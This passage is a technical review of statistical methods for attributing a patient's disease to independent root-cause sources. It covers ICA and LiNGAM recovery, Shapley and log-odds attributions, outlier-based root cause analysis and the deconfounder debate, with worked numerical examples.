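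| Model | Equation for a feature | How to get its source |
|---|---|---|
| LiNGAM | Weighted sum of the causes, plus $S_i$ | Residual of a linear regression |
| Additive noise | $m_i(PA_i) + S_i$ | Residual of a nonlinear regression |
| Heteroscedastic noise | $m_i(PA_i) + S_i\,\sigma_i(PA_i)$ | Residual divided by its typical size |
| Post-nonlinear | $h_i\bigl(m_i(PA_i) + S_i\bigr)$ | Undo $h_i$, then take the residual |

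Hyvärinen and colleagues report that in the post-nonlinear model with two variables, the data determine the causal direction except in five special cases. Strobl and Lasko object that the fitting procedures often get stuck on poor solutions.

For their model, they prove that cause and effect can be exchanged only if the distributions satisfy a certain differential equation. This would take an extraordinary coincidence, because once the backward relationship is fixed, two numbers determine the entire distribution of the effect. The familiar example of such a coincidence is linear equations with Gaussian noise. If the equations are nonlinear, even Gaussian sources can usually be recovered, because the direction can be inferred from the shape of the curve. However, the theorem covers only exact coincidences, and an algorithm working with data from a few thousand patients could still infer the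 wrong direction if the distributions nearly satisfy the equation.

The algorithm can't simply copy Direct LiNGAM. If $X$ affects $M$ and $M$ affects $Y$, both links can have the required form when the overall relation between $X$ and $Y$ does not, so comparing variables two at a time may mislead. Strobl and Lasko therefore work backwards from the last effects:

1. Use a series of conditional independence tests to find which pairs of variables are directly connected.
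2. For each variable, run the two regressions on its neighbours and measure how strongly the resulting source estimate depends on them.
3. Take the variable with the weakest dependence as a final effect, store its source and remove it from the graph.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no variables remain.

This works because a variable that affects nothing else has only its causes as neighbours, and its source is independent of them. Any other variable's neighbours include its effects, which depend on its source. The number of tests in the first step can grow as $p^r$, where $p$ is the number of variables and $r$ is the largest number of neighbours any of them has, so computing time makes the method hard to apply to thousands of billing codes.

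### Nonlinear ICA

A more general approach drops the causal graph and allows $X = g(S)$ for any smooth, invertible function $g$. Independence is then too weak to determine the sources, whether or not they are Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain this with a construction that Darmois published in 1952.

Any two features can be turned into a pair of independent sources by replacing the second with its percentile among records that have the same value of the first. In the bike example, this is the temperature's rank among days in the same season. A day is as likely to be at the 10th percentile as at the 90th, whatever the season, so the percentile is independent of the season. Season and percentile together determine the temperature, so they are a valid pair of sources, and they lead to the attributions (6, 1.5). The same construction also works in the other direction, with the temperature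 as one source and the season's percentile among equally warm days as the other. That pair is just as valid, but it gives 7.5 to the temperature and 0 to the other source.

One can even take any mixture of the two features and construct a second variable that is independent of it. Non-Gaussian sources therefore no longer resolve the ambiguity, which is worse than in the linear model. Many neural networks for finding hidden factors, such as variational autoencoders, also have the earlier rotation problem because they assume Gaussian factors.

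Additional information can restore identifiability. If the records form a time series, each source must also be independent of the other sources' past and future values, which excludes many false solutions. Data from several environments, such as hospitals or periods, can also help if the sources' distributions differ between environments but $g$ stays the same, because the sources must then be independent within every environment. The basic version of the theorem requires more environments than sources, and distributions that vary enough between environments.

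These conditions are hard to meet in medicine. A model with 2,000 sources would need more than 2,000 environments. That is far more than the number of hospitals in any network, though individual patients or time periods could serve as environments instead. It is also doubtful that $g$ stays the same across environments, because two hospitals may code the same disease differently.

Even if the theorem applies, each source can be recovered only up to a transformation of its values. This is harmless if the transformation can be undone, because no information is lost. But in the simplest models based on environments, only the squares of the sources can be recovered. If the season variable is symmetric around zero, its square doesn't distinguish summer from winter, so the season would get no credit in a model trained on the squares.

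Researchers have also tried restricting $g$, for example by limiting how many features each source can affect. This might suit medical records, since the signatures Lasko and colleagues found were close to zero for most features. But a restriction can be too strict. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that requiring the matrix of derivatives of $g$ to be orthogonal everywhere rules out all nonlinear functions.

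Lasko and colleagues still described nonlinear recovery as an active research area in 2025, and their own model is linear. It also doesn't use the order of the snapshots of a patient's record, though that order could help even with linear mixing. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that changes in the sources' variance, or correlations between each source's successive values, can identify the mixing matrix without relying on non-Gaussian distributions.

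### Fewer components than sources

The theorem for linear ICA assumes as many components as true sources. The Vanderbilt model has far fewer components than features, so the algorithm first had to compress the data with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of features that vary most. Lasko and colleagues think this compression "almost certainly" merged some important sources.

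The bike example shows what merging does. If we keep only one component, it is

$$C = 0.92\,S_1 + 0.38\,S_2,$$

with signature (0.92, 2.23). This is close to (1, 2), the signature of the first source, and someone might well name it "season". On the usual day the component gets 7.46 of the prediction of 7.5, which looks excellent, although about 1.28 of that comes from the day being unusually warm. On a day with $S_1 = 0$ and $S_2 = 2$, the season contributes nothing and the prediction is 6. The component called "season" would still get 5.1.

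Checking whether the components are independent can miss cases where a component merges several sources. If one component merges the first two sources and another merges the third and fourth, the two components are still independent. Components must be dependent only if they share a non-Gaussian source.

Merging sources can also attribute a harmful source's effect to a harmless one. Suppose two sources have the same distribution, but one raises the risk of a disease by 10 points per unit and the other has no effect. If the algorithm recovers only their sum, the best prediction rises by 5 points per unit of the sum, so the attribution is 5 points for a patient who has one unit of the harmless source and none of the harmful one.

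The group suspects that one of its signatures, which looks like bladder cancer and other cancers of the urinary and genital organs, is such a mixture. The data came from patients with lung disease and included too few examples of the other cancers to separate them. More components would probably help, but a complete model with one source for each feature needs at least 9,195.

### More sources than features

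The opposite problem arises if there are more sources than features. A hidden common cause of two features, for example, adds a source without adding a feature:

$$X_1 = S_1 + H, \qquad X_2 = S_2 + H.$$

A patient with $X_1 = X_2 = 1$ could have $H = 1$ and nothing else, or $S_1 = S_2 = 1$ and $H = 0$. Both explanations are possible even if we know the equations exactly, because the mixing matrix has more columns than rows and therefore no inverse. We can sometimes still recover the signatures in such models, but we can at best estimate an individual patient's source values as averages over the possibilities.

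### Measurement error

Measurement error also adds hidden sources, up to one per feature. Hyvärinen and Oja omit measurement error from the basic model for simplicity. Hyvärinen and colleagues partly justify this by noting that some components can represent noise, but a model with only as many components as features cannot represent a separate error for every feature as well as the other sources.

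The error can move credit between the sources as well as blur them. Suppose half of the variance in the recorded season is error. A regression of the temperature on the recorded season then has a slope of 1 instead of 2, so it removes only half of the season's effect from the temperature. On a day with $S_1 = 1$, $S_2 = 0.5$ and no error in the record, a method that still takes the season as the first variable gives the season 3 and the temperature's source 4.5. The correct values are 6 and 1.5. More data recorded in the same way would not correct the slope.

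A method can account for measurement error if the form of the error is known. *Root Causal Inference from Single Cell RNA Sequencing with the Negative Binomial* (Strobl, 2023) does this for measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Sequencing detects only a small proportion of a cell's RNA molecules, so the counts are low and noisy. A gene with an expected count of 2 has a count of zero in about 14% of cells, and one with an expected count of 0.5 has a count of zero in about 61%. A zero in one cell is therefore poor evidence of how active the gene was.

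Strobl models the true activity of a gene as an exponential function of the activity of its causes, multiplied by a source that follows a gamma distribution. The observed count follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the true activity scaled by how efficiently the laboratory process worked in that cell. Given the gene's causes, the gamma and Poisson variation together produce a negative binomial distribution, which statisticians already use for such counts.

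The algorithm first looks for genes whose counts fit a negative binomial distribution without any other genes as causes. It estimates their parameters and uses them to simulate activity levels free of counting noise. It then regresses the remaining genes on the simulated levels, finds those that now fit, and repeats this until it has placed every gene. Strobl proves that this recovers the model's parameters. In simulations, the method became more accurate with more cells, while methods that ignored counting noise did not. The algorithm is slow, taking nearly 19 minutes with 12 genes and 100,000 cells.

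But knowing the parameters isn't enough to recover a particular cell's source values, because the counting noise can't be undone. Strobl therefore simulates cells from the fitted model and averages Shapley values over each patient's diseased cells, which gives attributions for patients rather than individual cells.

Hospital records contain errors that are harder to model. In the Vanderbilt data, for example, a patient who never had a laboratory test gets the population median as the result. This makes the patient look typical, even if a source pushed the true value far from normal.

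## Computing the attributions and calling a source a root cause

After recovering the sources, a researcher fits a model that predicts the outcome from them and computes a Shapley value for each source. In the simplest case, computing each value takes one multiplication. Interpreting the values is harder, and so is deciding which ones justify calling a source a root cause of a patient's disease.

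### Root Causal Inference

The method that Strobl and Lasko call Root Causal Inference has three steps:

1. Run Direct LiNGAM on the features to obtain each patient's source values.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the diagnosis $D$ from the sources.
3. Multiply each source value by its coefficient.

Logistic regression works with log-odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, instead of the probability $p$. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 88% has 2 and 12% has −2. The fitted model and the attributions are

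$$\ln\frac{P(D=1\mid s)}{P(D=0\mid s)} = \alpha + \sum_i \delta_i s_i, \qquad \phi_i = \delta_i s_i.$$

This is the linear formula from before, with log-odds as the prediction. The mean drops out because the sources have mean zero.

In the train example, suppose delays are measured in minutes above the average, and the log-odds that a passenger complains are $-2 + 0.1X_3$. In terms of the sources, this is $-2 + 0.05S_1 + 0.1S_2 + 0.1S_3$. On the day when the trains added 20, 6 and 1 minutes of their own, the attributions to the three sources are 1, 0.6 and 0.1. A logistic regression on the delays would attribute all 1.7 to the third train, because that is the only train the passenger was on.

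Strobl and Lasko define a feature as a patient-specific root cause if its source is an ancestor of the diagnosis, with a chain of arrows leading from the source to the diagnosis, and the source's Shapley value is positive. All three trains are therefore root causes of the complaint. A source with a negative value counts as protective. If the diagnosis affects nothing else in the model, the first condition doesn't need a separate check, because a source that isn't an ancestor of the diagnosis is independent of it given any set of the other sources, and so has a Shapley value of zero.

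The theorem assumes that the features follow LiNGAM, and that the diagnosis depends on them through a logistic function and affects none of them. With unlimited data, the method then returns the true Shapley values, and a feature's Shapley value is positive exactly when the feature is a root cause for that patient. This second claim mostly restates the definition of a root cause. The theorem covers whether the values are computed correctly, and it can't show that the definition matches what a doctor means by a root cause.

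### An error in the shortcut

The theorem relies on the product $\delta_i s_i$ being the Shapley value, and under the paper's own definition it isn't. The definition values a coalition by first averaging the probability of disease over the unknown sources and then taking the log-odds. The product formula is correct if one takes the log-odds first and then averages:

$$v_{\text{defined}}(T) = \text{logit}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(D=1\mid S)\mid s_T\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{product}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{logit}\,P(D=1\mid S)\mid s_T\bigr],$$

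where logit stands for the log-odds of a probability.

Suppose that two sources are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, the log-odds of disease are $2S_1 + 2S_2$, and a patient has $S_1 = 1$ and $S_2 = -1$. If we know only that $S_1 = 1$, the log-odds are either 4 or 0, so the probability is either 98.2% or 50%. The average probability is 74.1%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05, whereas the average of the two log-odds is 2.

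| Known sources | Log-odds of the average probability | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $S_1 = 1$ | 1.05 | 2 |
| $S_2 = -1$ | −1.05 | −2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value of $S_1$ is about 1.05 by the definition and 2 by the product formula. The values differ because averaging over an unknown cause pulls the log-odds toward zero, even if that cause is independent of everything else. Statisticians call this the noncollapsibility of odds ratios.

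The error is easy to fix. In their paper on the heteroscedastic noise model, Strobl and Lasko define the value of a coalition as the average log-odds, which makes the product formula exact for a logistic model. They probably used that version in their first simulations too, because with 50 features the mean squared error of the estimates fell from 0.053 to 0.0044 to 0.0005 as the number of records rose from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000. If the true values had come from the written definition, the mean squared error should have levelled off.

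### Log-odds or probability

Correcting the formula doesn't settle whether log-odds are the right quantity to divide among the sources. For example, suppose a model's log-odds are $-2 + 2S_1 + S_2$, a patient has $S_1 = 1$ and $S_2 = 0.5$, and the only reference person has both sources at 0.

| Sources at the patient's values | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 11.9% |
| $S_1$ only | 0 | 50.0% |
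| $S_2$ only | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| Both | 0.5 | 62.2% |

In log-odds, the attributions are 2 for $S_1$ and 0.5 for $S_2$, whichever source comes first. In probability, $S_1$ adds 38.1 percentage points if it comes first and 44.0 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 41.0 points. The attribution of $S_2$, computed the same way, is 9.3 points.

If the disease were much rarer, with an intercept of −6 instead of −2, the log-odds attributions would still be 2 and 0.5. The patient's probability would rise only from 0.2% to 2.9%, and the probability attributions would be 2.0 and 0.6 percentage points. Strobl and Lasko say that the values don't depend on how common a disease is. This is true in one sense, which requires that the attributions use log-odds, the reference stays the same, and only the intercept changes when the disease becomes more common.

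The choice of scale can determine whether a source is a root cause, although *Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* allows any strictly monotonic function of the probability, such as its logarithm or log-odds, "to achieve the same idea". Suppose a single source $S$ equals −1 in 75% of people, 1 in 15% and 6 in 10%, so that its mean is zero, and the log-odds of disease are $-4 + S$. A patient with $S = 1$ has a predicted risk of 4.7%. The average log-odds are −4, which corresponds to a risk of 1.8%, so the source's attribution is +1 and it is a root cause. The average risk, however, is 10.0%, because the few people with $S = 6$ have a risk of 88%. On the probability scale the attribution is therefore −5.3 percentage points, and the source looks protective. The definition in the first paper also gives a negative value, about −0.8, so the product formula can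 give the wrong sign as well as the wrong size.

Log-odds are convenient because the sources' contributions add up in a logistic model, but patients and doctors will usually find a difference in probability easier to understand. A positive value measured against the average log-odds also doesn't guarantee a higher risk than average, though I expect most readers of a list of root causes to assume it does.

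The attributions also depend on the rule for dividing the change among the sources. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* describes integrated gradients, an alternative to Shapley values. This method moves all the sources together from reference values to their observed values and attributes to each source its part of the change along that path. For the first model in this section, it gives 40.3 and 10.1 points, the same 4:1 ratio as in log-odds, while Shapley values give about 4.4:1.

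### Nonlinear outcome models

In their second method, Strobl and Lasko replace the logistic outcome model with XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. They compute the attributions with TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree models that benefits from the sources being independent. Their theorem for this method assumes that the regressions, independence tests and Shapley value calculations are all perfect.

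A flexible model can capture effects that logistic regression misses. For example, if the log-odds are $S_1S_2$ and both sources are symmetric around zero, the coefficients in a logistic regression on the two sources are zero, so Root Causal Inference finds no root causes.

But with a nonlinear model, a source's attribution can also depend on the values of the other sources. In this example, the first source is 1 for both a patient with sources (1, 0.5) and a patient with (1, −0.5), but its attribution is 0.25 for the first patient and −0.25 for the second. A source exactly at its average can also have a nonzero attribution. If the log-odds are $S_1^2$ and the source has mean 0 and variance 1, the attribution at $S_1 = 0$ is −1, because the log-odds there are 0 and the average is 1. Changing the model can also unintentionally change the scale of the attributions, because standard SHAP software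 usually explains a random forest in probabilities and XGBoost in log-odds.

### Choosing the baseline

Strobl and Lasko's calculation compares the patient's value of a source with the average in the data, although the shock they have in mind changes the source from a healthy value to an unhealthy one. Barbero-Mota and colleagues describe the base value of SHAP as a reference "healthy" value, but it is an average prediction over whichever population the researcher supplies. For a model trained on patients with lung nodules, that population would normally be patients with nodules.

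Suppose a source is either present or absent, and its presence adds 2 to the log-odds of disease.

| Share of the reference population with the source | Patient with the source | Patient without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 |
| 90% | 0.2 | −1.8 |

In a specialist clinic where 90% of patients have the source, it barely shows in their attribution charts, and patients without it seem strongly protected. Comparing patients with healthy people would be closer to what Strobl and Lasko describe. But sources that are independent in the whole population generally aren't independent among people who stayed healthy. Someone who has one harmful source and no disease probably has few other harmful sources. A researcher who uses a healthy reference population therefore has to choose between marginal and conditional attribution again.

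No single baseline is correct, because the answer to "why?" depends on the comparison. Lee and colleagues give the example that the answer to why American GDP grew by 2% depends on whether the questioner expected 5% or is thinking of a country whose economy shrank. They prefer to draw the comparison from the natural distribution, because people look for abnormal causes. Oxygen is necessary for a forest fire, but it is almost always present, so replacing it with a typical value changes nothing and the fire is attributed to lightning. For the same reason, a source that nearly everybody in a clinic has looks unimportant, which is a drawback if doctors could treat it.

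A patient's equations can also differ from those of the baseline. Strobl and Lasko acknowledge that their method considers only changes in the source values and may miss, for example, a structural change in a protein that alters how it interacts with other molecules. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* handles this by comparing a normal model with an incident model and giving each variable two players, one for its equation and one for the distribution of its source. This requires enough data from the abnormal state to estimate how the equations changed, and a single patient with a rare mutation can't provide that much data.

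### Root causes of outliers

Engineers often ask a different question, such as why a website was unusually slow for one customer. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, score how unexpected each variable's value is given its direct causes, and use Shapley values to attribute the target's outlier score to its ancestors. Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in a paper with the same title, develop this into a full method that attributes the score to the sources. They assume that the causal graph and the equations are known and that each source value can be worked out from the observed features.

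Their outlier score measures how rarely a value at least as extreme occurs:

$$\text{score}(x) = -\ln P\bigl(\tau(X) \ge \tau(x)\bigr),$$

where $\tau$ is any measure of extremeness, such as the distance from the mean. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores 6.9. To find a source's contribution, they replace its value with a random draw and see how much less likely an event at least this extreme becomes. Averaging over the orders in which one replaces the sources gives Shapley values that add up to the score.

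If an alarm goes off only when two independent faults coincide, with probabilities of 1% and 10%, the first fault gets 4.6 of the total attribution of 6.9 and the second gets 2.3. The rarest necessary conditions get the most credit, so a fault that is present every day would get almost none, even though the alarm could not have gone off without it.

Sources that contribute very different amounts to a value can contribute equally to its outlier score. Let $Y = 10S_1 + S_2$, where both sources follow a bell curve with variance 1, and suppose both equal 2, so $Y = 22$. The first source supplies 20 of the 22. After redrawing only the first source, $Y$ is at least 22 exactly when the new value is at least 2. After redrawing only the second, the same is true of the second. The two probabilities are equal, so each source gets half of the outlier score, about 2.1 of 4.2. (Budhathoki and colleagues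 discuss this type of example in an appendix, where a slip in the algebra makes the two probabilities look different.)

This happens because a value even slightly below 22 no longer counts as the same event. Budhathoki and colleagues consider also counting values a little below the observed one, which would favour the first source, but decide against adding another parameter for the user to choose. They expect the problem to fade quickly as the number of variables grows.

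The required equations sometimes come from physics. Budhathoki and colleagues study a measuring station just below the point where three English rivers meet. They model the flow there as the sum of the flows at three upstream stations plus any water that enters in between, so the source is the downstream flow minus the three upstream flows. Hospitals rarely have equations like this for laboratory values.

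### Objections to outlier scores

Strobl and Lasko consider outlier definitions more suitable for factory machinery than for medicine, because not every outlier causes disease and not every disease comes from an outlier. The first point applies to a method that only ranks variables by how unexpected their values are, but the 2022 method gives no credit to an extreme source that doesn't affect the target.

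As for the second half, Budhathoki and colleagues point out that an outlier in the target need not come from an outlier in a source. If ten independent sources with equal effects are each one standard deviation above average, their sum is 3.2 standard deviations above its average. If the sources are normally distributed, a sum at least that high occurs about once in 1,300 cases, even though none of the ten values is unusual. However, a common disease isn't an outlier in any useful sense, and the objection seems right for common diseases.

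In the paper on the heteroscedastic noise model, Strobl and Lasko add five more objections. They vary in strength:

- The outlier score explains why a patient's symptoms are at least as severe as they are, while doctors want to eliminate the disease at any severity. This is a real difference between the two questions.
- Using a fixed diagnostic cut-off instead would make the attributions no longer specific to the patient. This goes too far. Every patient above the cut-off would get the same total, but the way it divides among the sources would still depend on the patient's own values.
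- The method needs the normal distribution of each source, which is hard to know in medicine, and using the distribution in the data makes the total depend on how common the disease is. That is true, but their own average over the data depends on the population too. (With a fixed cut-off, the total is 4.6 for a disease that affects 1% of people and 2.3 for one that affects 10%. It falls as the disease becomes more common, although they write that it rises.)
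- The method treats the diagnosis as an exact cut-off, while doctors sometimes disagree. This is a fair point, because nobody can work out the value of a diagnosis's own source from a yes or no.
- Computing the values takes much longer. Budhathoki and colleagues report exact results within minutes for up to tens of variables and recommend sampling the orders beyond that.

The strongest practical argument for Strobl and Lasko's approach is still that it doesn't start from a known causal graph.

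### Finding the culprit with less knowledge

In *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024) reduce what an analyst must know by looking for a single dominant root cause instead of dividing credit among all the variables. They also raise a statistical problem with the earlier approach, which relies on fitted equations at unusual values, where there are few records to fit them to. The same problem affects any patient with rare source values.

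Fixing the sources only in causal order does not require the full structural equations. For example, once the first train's delay is known, redrawing the second train's source is the same as drawing the second train's delay from its distribution given the first train's delay. Only the other orders require counterfactuals, so much of the need for structural equations comes from the Shapley average, which averages over all orders.

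Their simpler methods use only an outlier score for each variable. A weak anomaly rarely causes a much stronger one. Budhathoki and colleagues prove that if one variable has a score of at least $c$, the probability that another scores at least $c + d$ is at most $e^{-d}$. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation (2025)* extends this principle. If the scores along a causal chain are 1, 6, 5.5 and 5, the second variable is the likely root cause. An analyst who has the causal graph picks the variable whose score rises most above that of its highest-scoring parent.

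Without the graph, the analyst can list the variables with the highest scores. For $n$ variables with at most $m$ direct causes each, the probability of missing the root cause is bounded by

$$n\,m\,e^{-\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest score and the highest score left off the list. With 20 variables, at most three direct causes each and a gap of 8, the bound is 2%. The guarantee requires a graph in which no two variables are connected by more than one route, even ignoring the direction of the arrows, and a typicality condition on the scores. It also takes at least 3,000 normal records to estimate a score of 8, because a rarer event than 1 in 3,000 can't show up as such in a smaller sample.

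Other methods relax different requirements. In *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures*, Ikram, Lee and colleagues (2025) search for a single root cause when only part of the graph is known. In *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, Schkoda and Janzing (2026) allow feedback loops and need no graph, but assume linear equations and a strong disturbance. Their method returns a shortlist that contains the true root causes and any of their direct causes that lie on a loop with them. It works from one abnormal record, provided that the equations for all variables other than the root causes still hold. The method is attractive for medicine because feedback loops are common in the body, for example in the regulation of blood sugar and hormones.

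None of these methods can directly replace Root Causal Inference, which Strobl and Lasko designed for complex diseases. Several small contributions may add up in such diseases, so a search for a single root cause would fail. Locating an anomaly also doesn't explain it. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies (2026)* separates errors in measuring a variable from changes in the process that produces it. For example, a mistyped potassium result may look like a large shock to potassium, but it has no effect on the patient's heart.

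### Attributions and individual effects

Barbero-Mota and colleagues call these values individual treatment effects. *Sample-Specific Root Causal Inference with Latent Variables (2022)*, which extends the method to hidden variables, similarly relates them to the total effect in one sample. For a logistic model, this is right in one sense, because if the causal assumptions hold, $\delta_i s_i$ is the change in the patient's log-odds when the source moves from its average to its actual value, whatever values the other sources take.

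When sources interact, a source's attribution no longer equals the effect of changing that source alone. In the example with $S_1S_2$ and sources (1, 0.5), each source got 0.25. But changing $S_1$ from 0 to 1 with $S_2$ held fixed raises the result by 0.5, and so does changing $S_2$ from 0 to 0.5 with $S_1$ held fixed. These effects sum to 1, twice the prediction of 0.5, so attributions that must add up to the prediction can't equal them.

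Changing the scale from log-odds to probability can create an interaction where there was none. In the model with log-odds $-2 + 2S_1 + S_2$, moving $S_1$ from 0 to 1 raises this patient's risk by 44.0 points, from 18.2% to 62.2%, but its attribution is 41.0 points. For $S_2$, the effect is 12.2 points and the attribution is 9.3.

A researcher can compute the effect for this patient from the same model by replacing one source and keeping the rest. This is $\Phi$ in Strobl's counterfactual formulation, for a set containing only that source. It requires no Shapley averaging and is closer to what a doctor considering a treatment wants to know. Reporting it next to the Shapley value would take little extra work.

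A source can have a positive Shapley value even when removing it alone would change nothing. Lee and colleagues describe grass that is wet because it rained and a sprinkler was on. Removing either cause alone would leave the grass wet, but each gets a Shapley value of one half when the baseline is a day with neither. The same is true of a patient with two sources that are each sufficient for the disease. Both are root causes by Strobl and Lasko's definition, but removing only one would not have prevented the disease.

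A source can have a positive value even though it lowers the patient's risk. Suppose a patient has an overactive thyroid and takes too much of a drug that suppresses the thyroid. The risk of some complication is 10% with neither problem, 30% with either alone and 20% with both, because the two partly offset each other. Each source adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and subtracts 10 if it comes second, so each gets the average, +5. Both meet the definition of a root cause, but removing only one would raise the risk from 20% to 30%.

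Even without interactions, a positive value may be too small to matter. The definition requires only that it be above zero, and estimated coefficients are rarely exactly zero unless the fitting method forces them to be. With 2,000 sources, a patient could have hundreds of root causes, many of them due to chance. Strobl and Lasko allow a higher threshold if there is background knowledge about what effect would be clinically meaningful. Such a threshold depends on the scale, since a log-odds attribution of 0.5 corresponded to 9.3 percentage points in the common-disease example and 0.6 in the rare-disease example.

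Removing a source in the model also means assuming it never happened, which is different from treating it now. In Strobl's example of a widower with cirrhosis, the root cause is his wife's death. Nobody can undo that, and treating his grief now would not remove the scars from his liver. His doctor would probably start with his drinking, which the method classifies as a downstream effect.

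## Checking the causal assumptions

An attribution can be read as a cause of the outcome only if several conditions hold, and any of them can fail even when the model predicts well. Some of these failures can be detected in the data, though the most important one usually can't.

### A hidden cause of one source and the outcome

Let $U$ and $W$ be independent hidden variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

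$$S_1 = U + W, \qquad Y = 2U + \text{other, unrelated causes}.$$

$S_1$ has no effect on $Y$. A linear regression still gives it a coefficient of

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(S_1, Y)}{\text{Var}(S_1)} = \frac{2}{2} = 1.$$

A patient with $S_1 = 3$ gets an attribution of 3 for this source, although setting the source to zero would change nothing. As in the yellow fingers example, more records would not correct the error.

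If all the variables are normally distributed, the data look exactly as they would if $S_1$ caused $Y$ with a coefficient of 1. With other distributions, the data can look different. Suppose $U$ and $W$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability and $Y$ has no other causes. Then $Y$ is always 2 when $S_1 = 2$ and always −2 when $S_1 = -2$, but it can be either 2 or −2 when $S_1 = 0$. A simple linear effect with independent noise would produce the same spread at every value of $S_1$, so an analyst might doubt that $S_1$ causes $Y$. But a model in which $S_1$ affects both the average outcome and its spread fits just as well. With a yes-or-no diagnosis, the analyst wouldn't have even this reason for doubt, because any relation between $S_1$ and the diagnosis could be an effect of $S_1$ on the probability of the diagnosis.

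The best remedy is to measure $U$ or several features that it affects. ICA may then recover $U$ as a separate source, so that the first source contains only $W$ and its coefficient falls to zero.

Lasko and colleagues rely partly on this remedy. They write that their design approximately eliminates hidden causes shared by several sources, so the remaining concern is hidden causes that affect a single source and the outcome. They reason that a hidden variable affecting two sources would normally make those sources dependent on each other, while ICA returns sources that are nearly independent.

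The remaining assumption still rules out many hidden common causes. Lasko and colleagues describe each source as the output of a potentially large network of biochemical and environmental processes. Anything in that network that also affects the outcome through a path not captured in the record is a hidden common cause. For example, they want the COPD source to measure the effect of COPD on cancer apart from the smoking that causes both. If heavy smoking that nobody coded shows up mainly as COPD, the COPD source's attribution also includes the effect of that smoking.

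### The deconfounder and its critics

The assumption comes from *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2018), which proposed the deconfounder, a method for estimating the effects of many causes at once. In the paper's example, a producer wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre affects both the cast and the revenue, and it is missing from the data. But action films tend to have the same actors, so the casts contain information about the genre.

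The deconfounder fits a factor model, in which a hidden factor for each film explains why certain actors appear together. The analyst checks how well the model predicts the casts, estimates each film's factor, and adjusts for it as a substitute for the genre. A hidden variable that affects only one actor's casting doesn't make actors appear together, so Wang and Blei assume that no such variable affects revenue, an assumption they say is untestable.

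Barbero-Mota and colleagues cite this work for their own condition on confounding, but their clinical procedure treats the hidden factors as the causes, whereas the deconfounder adjusts for them.

*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) gives two counterexamples to the general claim behind such methods. In a version of the first with round numbers, there are three causes, each equal to $U$ plus its own independent noise, and $U$ and each noise term have variance 1. In one model, the causes do nothing and $U$ raises the outcome by 2 per unit. In the other, $U$ has no direct effect and each cause raises the outcome by 0.5 per unit. If the variables are normally distributed and the outcome has slightly more noise in the second model, both models produce identical data. D'Amour shows that adding more causes doesn't generally remove this ambiguity.

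In the second counterexample, the analyst can learn exactly how the hidden factor and the causes are distributed together. Suppose that among people with a certain combination of causes, half have $U = 1$ and half have the outcome. The data don't show whether these are the same people. If $U = 1$ in 20% of the whole population, giving everyone this combination could produce the outcome in as few as 20% of people, if it occurs exactly when $U = 1$, or as many as 80%, if it occurs exactly when $U = 0$. D'Amour proves that without assumptions about the form of the outcome model, the data determine the effect only if there is no confounding. Imai and Jiang's *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019) likewise concludes that the method needs additional restrictions, which may severely limit its use.

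Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, object to the logic itself. Causes that are independent of one another, given some factor, may still be related to a hidden cause of the outcome. Their first counterexample applies directly to independent sources. Let $Y_0$ be the outcome that a patient will have whatever the sources do, and let these four combinations be equally common:

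| $S_1$ | $S_2$ | $Y_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two sources are independent, and neither alone is related to the outcome, but together they predict it perfectly. For a patient with the outcome, each source gets a Shapley attribution of 0.25 under a flexible model, although neither affects the outcome. The example shows that independent sources can be confounded jointly even when neither is confounded alone, though such an exact balance must be rare in medicine.

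Wang and Blei (2020) reply in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, where they adopt a refined assumption suggested by Imai and Jiang. A single hidden variable must make all the causes independent, contain no more information than it needs to do so, and, together with the measured covariates, account for all the confounding. The causes must also determine this variable exactly. Wang and Blei point out that the counterexamples violate these conditions, but concede that one counterexample satisfies their original definition.

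Ogburn and colleagues agree that the new assumptions are enough to control for confounding, but argue that the original theorems about effects fail under them. If the causes determine the hidden variable, nobody can observe the same causes with a different value of that variable. They compare this to asking for the average outcome when $A = 1$ and $A^2 = 10$.

This last problem doesn't affect independent sources, because their values can occur in any combination. A 2019 reply to the critics, also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, advises against using the deconfounder when the causes affect one another, as the features in a medical record do. Independent sources don't affect one another, so they avoid that problem too.

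The refined assumption is less helpful, however, when the sources are already independent. No hidden variable is then needed to make them independent, and the assumption reduces to the ordinary one that nothing hidden connects the sources to the outcome. Decomposing the record can turn some hidden causes into sources, which is an advantage. But when the sources are the causes of interest, a causal interpretation requires the ordinary assumption in full, and calling it an assumption about single causes makes it sound weaker than it is.

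### Hidden causes shared by several features

In *Sample-Specific Root Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, Strobl and Lasko present Extract Errors with Latents, an algorithm for features that share hidden causes. It recovers the sources it can and marks the others.

Suppose that unrecorded snow, $L$, delays both the first and the second train:

$$X_1 = L + S_1, \qquad X_2 = 0.5X_1 + L + S_2, \qquad X_3 = X_2 + S_3.$$

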